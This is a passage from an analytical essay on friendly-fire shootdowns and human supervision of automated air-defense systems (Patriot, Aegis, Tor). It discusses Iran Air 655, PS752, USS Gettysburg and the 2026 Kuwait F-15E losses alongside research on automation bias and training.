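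These cases do not show which setting is safer. Thirty-seven people died on *Stark* with the gun on standby, and one died on *Iwo Jima*. But uneventful use leaves no public record, and nobody has published how many hours crews have run Phalanx in automatic mode, how many friendly aircraft passed safely through its range, or how often an officer stopped it from firing.

### Uncounted errors

The Patriot record has the same gap, even though investigators studied it closely. Riggs reports that none of the electronic data recorders in the battalion that shot down White was working, and that soldiers had long complained about breakdowns and a shortage of spares. In Kuwait he saw an officer writing daily reports about the false tracks. The officer said these went to higher command, but the Army's published account of Patriot's performance in the war did not mention them. Hawley mentions anecdotes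 of similar close calls in 1991. If crews rejected many false missiles for each one they fired at, they were a better safeguard, and the software less reliable, than the two deadly engagements suggest.

The cause of even a confirmed loss can take a long time to establish. Central Command published its summary of White's death 20 months afterwards. On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, an account that resembles the 2003 incidents. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. If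 they are right, a pilot may have fired the missiles rather than a battery in automatic mode.

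## Shootdowns in which people made the decision

In four shootdowns since 1988, a person with authority to fire had little time and chose to shoot. Comparing these cases with the Patriot losses helps us judge how much automation was to blame for those losses. Two of the shootdowns destroyed airliners, killing 466 people, and the other two destroyed American fighters, whose crews survived. As with the accidents involving automatic modes, we can't calculate an error rate from these cases, but we can ask whether a machine would have avoided each mistake.

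### Iran Air 655: what the captain was allowed to do

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. Seven minutes later, the cruiser shot it down with missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system recorded the airliner's flight and many of the buttons the crew pressed, but not what the captain had called up on his display. In the official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared these recordings with the crew's testimony.

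The Navy had revised its rules of engagement after the attack on *Stark* the year before to stress that a captain did not have to wait for the other side to shoot first. He had to identify an aircraft positively before declaring it hostile, unless it committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Commanders on the scene could declare an aircraft hostile themselves if they had no time to consult a superior. Aboard *Vincennes*, only the captain, Will Rogers, and his tactical action officer could release weapons.

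A separate instruction required crews to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Bandar Abbas was both a civil airport and a military airfield, so airliners and fighters taking off from there got the same label. The instruction worked much like an Aegis doctrine statement that assigns an identity, except that people applied it. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that even if nobody had reported a fighter, the aircraft would have stayed "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, decided afterwards to have the instruction corrected.

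### The seven minutes

The table combines the ship's recordings with the main events in its combat information center, in local time.

| Time | Distance | Recorded altitude | Aboard *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 87 km | 900 ft | Radar picks up the aircraft over the runway |
| 10:20 | 63 km | 6,160 ft | An operator reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | 52 km | 7,000 ft | The ship tells its task force commander that it intends to fire at 20 nautical miles (37 km) |
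| 10:22 | 37 km | About 10,000 ft | Rogers decides to wait |
| 10:23 | 30 km | 11,230 ft | Late in this minute, an operator begins reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24:05 | About 21 km | About 12,500 ft | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 19 km | 12,950 ft | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 10:24:43 | 15 km | 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

The airliner climbed steadily and stayed inside its air corridor. Its transponder sent only a Mode 3 code, the kind that civil aircraft use, and Aegis recorded the code correctly.

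The report of an F-14 came from a separate IFF display. The operator had pointed his equipment at the airliner as it took off, then left the range setting at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while it flew away. Radio signals were carrying unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered instead of the airliner, with a Mode 2 code, which only military aircraft use. Several people heard "F-14" on the internal circuit, and most of them treated it as fact from then on.

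One officer had doubts, and at 10:21 he jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft). Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the call. He was busy with the gunboats, one of his two main guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell off the desks.

The false reports of a descent are harder to explain. A petty officer gave them repeatedly, shouting by the end, although the read-out on his own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. Fogarty called in Navy medical experts, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. Fogarty also thought the man might have read out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes, or confused the two figures himself. Three others also remembered a descent, but they had been listening to the same circuit,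 so, like the two Patriot radars near Karbala, they were not independent sources. Another man remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which turned out to be the altitude of the wreck 33 seconds after the missile hit.

Aegis may have added to the confusion. Early in the flight, the system changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131. Three minutes later, a British ship's data link gave the old number to a friendly aircraft about 200 km away, and an operator on *Vincennes* called up that aircraft's track for five seconds. Fogarty found that no two aircraft shared the number 4131, but somebody could still have asked about 4474 by mistake.

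*Vincennes* and the nearby frigate USS *Sides* sent nine radio warnings between them. Five were on a military distress frequency, although the Navy's briefing for arriving ships had advised that airliners would not answer on it. The other four were on the civil distress frequency, which Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy to monitor while climbing. American ships in the Gulf could not easily call air traffic control because each had only one suitable radio, which was tuned to the distress frequency and could take an hour to retune.

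Rogers gave heavy weight to the aircraft's silence. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and only two were airliners. The ships apparently fired at none of them. The crews were therefore used to challenging Iranian military aircraft and had little reason to expect that an aircraft ignoring them would be an airliner.

The captain of *Sides* decided the same aircraft was no threat. His ship was about 33 km from *Vincennes* and had the aircraft's correct altitude. Two of his crew had identified it as a regular passenger flight, though the officer they told did not remember hearing them. The comparison is a little unfair to Rogers because *Sides* was not under attack from gunboats, but it does show that people had some chance of judging the aircraft correctly from the sensor data.

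### No automatic mode fired

The recordings contradict some later accounts that blame the shot on Aegis's automatic mode. As the aircraft approached, the missile supervisor asked the system more than 20 times to assign a guidance radar. The system rejected each request because the air-warfare coordinator had not completed his part of the sequence. The coordinator, an inexperienced officer, kept pressing "engage" while the system was prompting him to select a weapon.

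The coordinator pressed the correct button three seconds after Rogers turned the key. The supervisor then assigned a radar, asked for spoken confirmation of the order and pressed "firing authorize" at 10:24:19. Three people had to act before the first missile could launch, and any of them could have refused.

One weapon on the ship, a Phalanx gun, was in an automatic mode, but its "hold fire" setting was on and the airliner never came within its range. The other Phalanx was out of order. Censors blacked out part of the inquiry's list of active doctrine statements, so we cannot know every rule Rogers had loaded into Aegis, but the sequence of button presses shows that the launch was not automatic.

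Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied on its information alone. Before the inquiry was public, Pentagon sources were already blaming the operators, as Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported. But the large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude, and the consoles gave a number without indicating whether it was rising or falling. Crowe asked for a display that would do so. (Ding's *Machine Failing* goes further and traces the accident to the way the Navy developed the software.)

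Crowe doubted that the reports of a descent mattered, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked within the next nine miles. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal". The timing gives his view some support. Rogers had held his fire at 20 nautical miles, when the altitudes he was hearing were still correct, and decided to shoot within about half a minute of the first false report. But the aircraft was also nearing the ten-mile mark, where his missiles would become less effective, so either the reports or the range could have prompted him.

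### A superior who agreed

Rogers had time to ask permission to fire. His staff reported an approaching F-14 to the task force commander, an admiral in Bahrain, nearly three minutes before the firing key was turned. The admiral agreed to the engagement provided the ship warned the aircraft first. His flagship's tactical data link was down, and he had no time to check the report by other means. He could easily have revoked permission, but he knew only what *Vincennes* had told him.

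Involving a superior in the decision did not provide a second opinion. An admiral who had to approve each shot of an automatic system, but saw only the label the system had given the target, would not provide one either. After the launch, the crew still had about 20 seconds to switch off the radar that guided the missiles, but they had no reason to.

Whether an automatic mode would have spared the airliner depends on the rule entered. A doctrine statement for missiles skimming the sea would not have applied to an aircraft climbing through 12,000 feet at less than 200 m/s. But Rogers first intended to fire at any "F-14" that came within 20 nautical miles without answering. If he had entered that rule with the same mistaken label, the system would have fired more than a minute earlier, and he would have lost the chance to change his mind, as he briefly did. More automation would have helped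 most in checking the crew's reports against the recorded track, for example by sounding an alarm when someone reported a descent while the radar measured a climb.

The Pentagon's first public account repeated the crew's mistakes. Crowe said the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 mph outside its corridor, but all three details were wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty found no negligence and held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. The secretary of defense, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the one administrative censure Crist had issued, as his covering memorandum in the U.S. Department of Defense file records. He also promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

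### Ukraine International 752: a rule against firing in silence

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and put the air defenses around Tehran on high alert in case the Americans retaliated. At 6:14 a.m. a Revolutionary Guard crew operating a Tor, a short-range air-defense vehicle, launched a missile at a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off from the city's main airport, then launched a second 30 seconds later. All 176 people on board died.

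Under Iran's procedures, the operator had no authority to fire on his own. World of Aviation quotes the country's civil aviation authority as saying that an operator who cannot reach the coordination center and receives no fire command is "not authorised to fire". This rule is much stricter than the American Army's rule for a battery that loses contact, and closer to Malinovsky's final order to Pliyev in 1962.

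Iran's investigators described four errors. OPSGROUP, an organization for flight crews and dispatchers, quotes their conclusion that if any one of the errors had not occurred, "the aircraft would not have been targeted".

1. The crew had set up the vehicle with its direction reading 105 degrees off.
2. The operator noticed a target and tried to report it to the coordination center, but the message did not get through.
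3. He identified the target as a threat.
4. He fired without an answer, against the rule.

The numbers in the first step are consistent. The airliner was on a heading of 309 degrees. Adding 105 degrees and subtracting a full circle gives 54, close to the 56 degrees the operator reportedly saw. An aircraft leaving Tehran for the northwest would have looked like one coming from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. Even so, the investigators thought the operator had enough information to recognize an airliner, according to Rappler. The aircraft was following its assigned path with its transponder on.

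Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, does not accept this as a sufficient explanation. Its forensic team agreed in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* that a misalignment would have had this effect, but thought the unit should have noticed such a large error during its six hours in position. Other airliners had left the airport that morning. Those that took the same route would also have appeared to come from the southwest on a misaligned display, but the unit did not fire at them.

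The team's larger objection concerns the people above the operator. Under standard practice, an immediate commander would have supervised the vehicle's work and kept it connected to the wider air picture, but Iran did not explain where he was or what he did. A military coordination center had civil radar data and flight information for the airliner. In *Command and Control Failures*, the team notes that it found no evidence in Iran's report on whether anyone passed this information to the missile crew. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* holds Iran's civil and military authorities fully responsible.

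Much of this reasoning assumes that the Guard was working as a competent air-defense force normally does, and it may not have been. The reasoning does not prove that somebody ordered the shot, but it is a good reason to distrust an account in which the government responsible for the shootdown blames one crew for nearly all the active mistakes, particularly since Iranian officials at first misled the public about the cause.

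The operator did not have permission to fire, so there was none to revoke. Commanders had to reach him to stop him, and according to Iran, they could not, even in the half minute between the missiles. They had better opportunities earlier, because the military had taken over the approval of departures that night. It cleared this flight at 6:10, less than five minutes before the first launch. It could have kept airliners on the ground until the alert ended, which would have protected the passengers whatever the missile crew did.

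A physical lock would have made the rule harder to break. If the Tor had needed a code from the coordination center, as a nuclear weapon with a permissive action link does, the operator would have been unable to fire after losing the connection, rather than just forbidden to. But the lock would also leave a crew cut off by a real attack unable to defend itself. Automatic firing based on the same misaligned display would have been no safer unless the software also used the transponder's signal. An automatic check of the vehicle's alignment might have prevented the first error.

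### USS *Gettysburg*: returning jets taken for missiles

On 22 December 2024, as in 1988, a US Navy Aegis cruiser shot down an aircraft by mistake. The USS *Gettysburg* was a newer version of the same kind of ship, and this time there was a real missile threat. At around 3 a.m. in the Red Sea, it fired Standard missiles at two F/A-18s returning from attacks on Houthi targets in Yemen to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*, which the cruiser was escorting. It narrowly missed one jet and hit the other, whose two airmen ejected and survived.

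The Navy published its investigations of the carrier group's accidents a year later. According to Business Insider's report, which Ubiratã Online reprinted, the cruiser's crew mistook both jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles. They also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three causes: the cruiser and the rest of the group had trained together too little, cohesion across the group was poor, and the cruiser lacked "forceful backup." Forceful backup is the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up, and persisting, when a superior is about to make a mistake. The officer on *Vincennes* who called out "possible COMAIR" once, and got a raised hand in reply, gave backup, but not forcefully enough to change anything.

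The summary does not mention which mode Aegis was in. People very likely chose to fire, though they may have relied on the system's labels. The finding about backup makes sense only if somebody was deciding, as does the fact that the crew targeted a third aircraft but spared it.

The summary also leaves out the rules of engagement. As with the Tornado, the right of self-defense probably made the identification matter more than the weapons control status. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) describes continual danger from Houthi ballistic missiles, anti-ship missiles and drones, although officials insisted that the accident was preventable.

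The Navy's code word for stopping such a shot, "Bittersweet," warns everyone on the radio that one friendly force may be about to hit another. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a series of mistakes over about five minutes, by the end of which the call could no longer help. Unlike the admiral in Bahrain, others in the group had information of their own, because the carrier's crew knew that its aircraft were returning. The code word lets any of them quickly revoke the authority to fire, but someone must first realize that the cruiser is about to fire and at what.

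Air Force Times also lists failed equipment and rushed training among the causes. Reliable automatic sharing of friendly aircraft positions would plausibly have helped more than anything done at the moment of firing. Automatic launch would probably have made matters worse. The crew's hesitation saved the third jet, and a rule broad enough to include the first two might well have included it too.

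### Kuwait, March 2026: established and reported facts

The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait is the least understood of the four. Friendly fire brought the jets down at about 7 a.m. on 2 March, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) described, on 24 September, Congressional Research Service figures that list the aircraft as friendly-fire losses. Accounts of who fired and why come only from press reports, and CENTCOM does not appear to have published its findings.

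In its first statement, CENTCOM blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses." Jennings (2026), in *US F-15Es shot down by Kuwaiti ‘friendly fire', crews eject*, observed that these could have been fighters or ground batteries and that neither CENTCOM nor Kuwait had named the unit. On 3 March the Wall Street Journal cited three people familiar with initial reports who blamed a single Kuwaiti F/A-18. TWZ could not confirm this in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* but thought it fitted the damage to one of the aircraft. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that the pilot may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones.

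The physical evidence also points to the fighter. A former Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six airmen suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. Such missiles need no radar guidance, so the American crews may have had no warning. Ground fire could still have brought down some of the aircraft, but the fighter is the better explanation at present.

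The Kuwaiti pilot's orders are not public. The former pilot said the usual procedure is to send an IFF challenge and, if no friendly reply comes, to go and look at the aircraft. Even an aircraft without a working transponder is not a target unless it shows hostile intent. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky* reported that investigators were checking the jets' IFF, whether the Kuwaitis knew the jets' planned routes, and whether the two sides could communicate. The day before the shootdown, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port.

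If the reports are right, this case counts against the view that a person looking at the target is the surest safeguard. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* calls it "bizarre" that the engagement took place within visual range. An F-15E is a large twin-engined jet, and the only Iranian aircraft that looks much like it is the F-14. This is a guess, but a pilot who expected Iranian aircraft could still have seen what he expected, as the petty officer on *Vincennes* did.

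A controller on the ground might have stopped the second and third shots if he had learned of the first in time. Nobody has published the time between the shots or whether the pilot had to ask for approval. An automatic block on firing at any aircraft that returns a valid friendly code would have helped if the transponders were working and the Kuwaiti jet could read them, but it would not have protected the Tornado in 2003, whose transponder was not responding.

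| Case | Trigger | Time to decide | Safeguard | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Unanswered warnings and a supposed F-14 closing on the ship | Under four minutes, the last of them critical | Positive identification or hostile intent; superior's agreement | False reports reached both the captain and the admiral |
| Ukraine International 752 | Supposed attacker from the southwest | Not established; 30 seconds between missiles | No shot without an order from the center | On Iran's account, the operator fired anyway |
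| *Gettysburg* | Supposed anti-ship missiles | About five minutes for the whole sequence | Crew backup; the "Bittersweet" call | Too little challenge on the ship; the call came too late |
| Kuwait | Alert over Iranian drones; the reason for firing is not public | Not public | IFF, then a visual check, in normal practice | Not established |

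## Research on people who supervise automatic weapons

People who decide when to fire make mistakes, as the crew of *Vincennes* did. In an automatic mode, a person has the narrower task of watching the weapon and stopping it when it is about to make a mistake. The most detailed evidence on how well people do this comes from Hawley, the Army psychologist who led the study of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns. He was an air-defense officer in the early 1970s and began working on Patriot later that decade. He has grown less optimistic, and in 2017 he called reliable supervision of a complex automated system in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation".

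### Watching is a different job from operating

A soldier who runs Patriot in semi-automatic mode handles each target himself, which keeps him in practice. In automatic mode the software handles the targets, and the soldier has to notice its rare mistakes.

Hawley thinks people are bad at supervising automatic weapons for several connected reasons. People struggle to stay alert when nothing happens for hours. Major General Michael Vane, the air-defense chief who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The soldier panics because he has not been handling the tracks and has no clear picture of what is flying, so he notices a problem late and then has to work out the situation before he can judge whether to intervene. His skills also fade without use. Simulators help only partly, because the unusual situations in which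 he is needed are the hardest to train for. Each day without a visible mistake also gives him a reason to check the software less.

Designers often automate a task because a machine seems to do it better than a person, then keep a person to catch the machine's mistakes. That person has to understand how the software reaches its conclusions, which the operator of a simpler weapon never had to know. Hawley therefore thinks that automation often increases the need for training. But after the 1991 Gulf War, the Army shortened its operators' training and put less experienced soldiers in the crews.

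The training also taught the wrong things. The Army's board of inquiry criticized its "rote drills". Hawley explained in 2007 that instructors taught air battles much as they taught equipment setup, by having soldiers master a fixed routine. Commanders considered a crew ready for combat because it performed the routine well, but the routine did not teach soldiers to doubt a label on the screen. The board considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even with someone at the console.

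Hawley had made much of this argument in a 1992 paper. After the shootdowns, he recalls, a senior member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. But he did not publish the 1992 version, so outsiders cannot compare the prediction with the events. He also claims only that his field can predict what kinds of mistakes people will make, not when or how often. And his evidence comes from crews the Army had trained badly, so it shows that they supervised Patriot poorly, but not that nobody could do better.

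### What the Army tried after 2003

In October 2004 Hawley's team recommended that the Army give operators real control over engagements and make them much more expert. The Army spent part of 2005 and 2006 preparing a unit to test new Patriot software written to correct faults seen in Iraq. It also added a battalion-level coordination center, similar to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser, acknowledging that two people in a van could no longer run an air battle alone.

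The crews completed the scheduled training but did not reach the required level of skill. Hawley writes that shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the faults that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. Testers rewrote many of the events to match the crews' abilities, which made the test less informative. The Army's evaluators concluded that the Army's training standard did not fully prepare operators for the demands of the upgraded system.

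Army rules made it easier to correct the equipment than the training. When a test showed that equipment was faulty, the program's manager had to submit a plan to fix it, and the evaluator monitored progress. The evaluator could tell the training commands about a problem, but believed he had no authority to demand a plan from them. The request to release the new software to units mostly left out the crews' difficulties.

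Hawley's team then worked with the Army's Air Defense School to show what better training would look like. Expert operators taught soldiers from a working Patriot unit by "deliberate practice", or repeated work on difficult cases with feedback. Hawley reported in Armed Forces Journal that the trial went well, but he gave no scores and no comparison with soldiers trained in the usual way. Patriot units could afterwards acquire the extra simulators, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered most important. It also kept moving soldiers to other jobs too soon, although research suggests they need several years of full-time work to become competent.

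The Army has barely tried Hawley's main remedy, and nobody knows how well a properly trained crew would supervise Patriot. Hawley himself wrote in 2017 that he no longer knew what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon.

### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can compare groups of people under the same conditions, which Hawley could not do. Many concern automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. A person with this bias may follow wrong advice or fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

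Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, argued in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) that people tend to stop looking for contrary evidence once a computer has offered a solution, and that time pressure can make this worse. She was writing about military systems and drew on earlier experiments, largely in aviation. For *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), she and Stephanie Guerlain had Navy personnel monitor simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent new targets. The experiment measured how much one person can supervise and did not test whether people trust the machine too much.

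Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested reliance on advice by asking participants to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, participants saw ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each. They gave an answer, usually received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

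| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Guerlain | 42 US Navy personnel | Supervising 8, 12 or 16 missiles | Performance and awareness of the situation significantly worse with 16 |
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults in nine countries | Least, middling and most background in AI | 20%, 25% and 16% changed their answer after AI advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public of similar age and education | Cadets and public when the AI was wrong | 8.3% of cadets' answers and 18.2% of the public's followed the wrong advice |

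Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI rely on it too much, while those who know a lot are better judges of it. Their measure does not quite show this, because they counted every change of answer, including those in which good advice corrected a mistake. The task was also too hard for many participants, who therefore had good reason to take advice. On average, participants identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, or 53 percent, when guessing would give 50. When the adviser was described as extensively tested, participants changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an AI.

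A later experiment by Horowitz and Kahn suggests that the people who do this work in the military would perform differently from the general public, which the two researchers had seen no reason to expect in 2023. Cadets and the public differed by about ten percentage points, and the 95 percent confidence intervals do not overlap (4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets, 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public). The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, knowledge of AI and scores in the practice rounds.

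Kahn and colleagues, one of whom works at West Point, think military education may explain the difference between the cadets and the public, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The academy selects its students, so the cadets may have differed from the public before they enrolled. The cadets also took part in 2025, three years after the public, and by then many more people had used AI tools and perhaps seen them fail.

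Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of trials. These figures probably exaggerate people's distrust. The cadets' figure covers 516 trials, close to the total number of easier trials in which they received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 4/9, or about 524). If the researchers counted all of these, the "rejections" include many trials in which a cadet's first answer was already right and didn't need to change.

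Kahn and colleagues also cite a finding that is more directly relevant to Patriot. In a 2016 review of earlier experiments, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more errors of this kind when an aid was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. More accurate software may therefore make its supervisor worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

### What the laboratory leaves out

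In the aircraft experiments, people made their own judgment before seeing the advice, but a Patriot operator sees the software's label first and so may never form an independent opinion. The participants also had to choose to follow the advice, whereas a weapon in automatic mode fires if the operator does nothing. The most relevant error is therefore a failure to act, which Kahn and colleagues say their design could not measure.

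Rare mistakes are hard to study in a short experiment. The cadets typically finished the whole survey in 12 minutes. The advice in these two experiments was wrong about half the time. If Patriot mislabeled one friendly flight in 4,000, a volunteer who judged a flight every 20 seconds would work for about 22 hours, on average, before seeing an error.

The participants were also sitting safely at a computer, unlike a crew who have slept poorly for several nights and believe that a missile is coming at them. Nobody outranked them in the exercise, whereas on *Vincennes* an officer who suspected that the aircraft was an airliner had to tell the captain so during a gun battle.

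Some evidence from outside the military suggests that real crews would do better than volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments in which people received AI advice, and found little or no automation bias in most of those where experts did tasks similar to their usual work. Many of the studies with a clear bias had used paid online volunteers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. A Patriot crew has a very large stake, and it has expertise if the Army provides it. Nobody has measured whether these advantages outweigh the effects of fear and lack of time.

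### Is human control a formality?

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that decades of automation in air defense have left human operators with very little real influence over particular decisions to fire. Operators often do not understand how the system works, lack the information to question it, and have too little time. Bode and Watts add that governments have come to treat this arrangement as normal, which lowers the standard for what they will accept as human control over other weapons.

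Hawley supports the first part of this claim. He writes that for about twenty years, American air-defense systems operated under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody clearly defined. Officials could say they had met it with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

The best reply to Bode and Watts is that a ship's captain exercises control when he decides whether to switch the gun on and for how long, not in the last few seconds, where they look for it. Hawley also accepts that a heavy missile attack could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot, and that a crew who distrust the system too much can do harm by interfering. But control in advance is limited by how well the commander knows what the weapon will do, and in 2003 commanders had a poor understanding of what Patriot would do.

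Supervisors sometimes prevent a mistake. Two Patriot crews in Iraq reportedly held fire on false missile tracks, one because it had time to check the track and the other because it no longer trusted its display. The veto therefore seems to be a "formality" for a gun that opens fire two seconds before impact, but that word seems too strong when a crew has a minute and a reason for doubt.

Giving the decision back to people would not necessarily help either. On the *Vincennes*, Aegis correctly recorded the airliner's transponder code and climb, but the crew mistakenly believed one another over the recorded data. A warning to trust the machine less would not have saved the passengers. Kahn and colleagues also cite this case, but they overstate what Aegis did when they say that it correctly identified the airliner as civilian and the crew rejected the answer.

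### Faults that are older than the crew

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* that an inquiry that begins with the crew's behavior starts too late. The American military has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and writes the program, and its users try it near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding expects this method to produce confusing displays. It also gives developers few chances to learn how crews will use the system, and leaves known faults in place because it is too late to redesign anything.

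In 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery failed to intercept the missile because a timing error in its software, which grew the longer the computer ran, had made its tracking less precise. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

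The 2003 shootdowns partly fit Ding's explanation, because the Army went to war with a classification fault that its own tests had revealed. But the Army's decisions as a user also mattered, since it adopted the automatic mode against its original guidance and then cut its crews' training. Ding accepts that the crews were inexperienced and that developers would have struggled to discover the false tracks that interference between radars can produce.

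He doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because they had so little time. The RAF's board said that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, but Hawley put it at less than ten seconds. A well-trained crew could have queried the label if they had a minute, but would probably have had to accept it if they had only ten seconds.

Ding's evidence on *Vincennes* is more specific and comes from Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with similar systems. In the 1970s he urged his superiors to add an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it, but Aegis went to sea without one. He says the Navy reviewed the written requirements and then came for a single meeting of a few hours. Jaffe was recalling these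 events decades later, but Admiral Crowe asked for the same kind of indicator after the shootdown.

The General Accounting Office, which investigates government programs for Congress, had also found many limitations in the tests of Aegis. It finished its interviews in March 1988, four months before the shootdown, so hindsight could not have influenced the answers. According to Ding, crews in some tests could work out roughly when a target would appear and from which direction.

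A climb indicator would have helped only with the false reports that the airliner was descending, not with the report of an F-14 or the instruction to assume the worst about aircraft from Iran. Other Aegis cruisers had gone to sea with the same basic design, and none shot down an airliner. The design can explain why a crew under pressure was likely to misread an altitude, but not why this crew fired.

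Ding compares three accidents, including a destroyer's collision in 2017, with one success, a flight-planning program that Air Force programmers corrected with its users' help during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. All four cases are American. The waterfall method was common and also produced many systems that had no such accident, so these cases cannot show how much it adds to the risk. Ding's explanation also overlaps with Hawley's, which blames the waterfall method too, and much of Ding's evidence about Patriot comes from Hawley.

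### Telling the explanations apart

The Army's test of the new Patriot software did not show whether the crews or the design mattered more, because the crews were poorly prepared. Nobody could tell whether their mistakes came from the software or from a lack of skill. Hawley makes this criticism of Army testing in general.

A better test would vary the training, the display and the time available separately. Some crews would train by deliberate practice and others in the usual way, and half of each group would use a display that experienced operators had helped design. All crews would face the same attacks, with a few friendly aircraft that the software mislabels as missiles.

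If Hawley is right about training, crews who had practiced on difficult cases should stop more of the wrong shots on either display, especially in unfamiliar situations. If Ding is right, a better display should help even crews without that practice a great deal. If Bode and Watts are right, neither change would make much difference when crews had only a few seconds to decide. The test would also have to count the real missiles that got through, since a crew that stopped every shot would never hit a friendly aircraft.

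Such a test would need long shifts, few errors and a superior who wants a quick answer. Records of ordinary duty would be cheaper and more realistic. If consoles logged every label crews questioned and every shot they stopped, researchers could compare units that use the same software but train differently.

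## Whether the old arrangements are a guide to machine-speed war

Governments are already deciding, without waiting for evidence of this kind, what commanders may leave to software in cyber operations and missile defense. Both sides of the debate appeal to the history of Aegis, Patriot and Eisenhower's generals. The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about which old cases resemble the new ones and how much an uneventful record proves.

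### Eighty years of homing weapons

Work argues that the United States has used weapons with some autonomy for eighty years and has kept them within narrow limits. He starts with Fido, a torpedo that Allied aircraft dropped on German submarines from May 1943 and that steered itself toward the sound of its target. Weapons that choose their own targets came later. CAPTOR, a mine the Navy introduced in 1979, was designed to be anchored in deep water, listen for Soviet submarines and release a torpedo at one. It ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were, so there was almost nothing it could hit by mistake.

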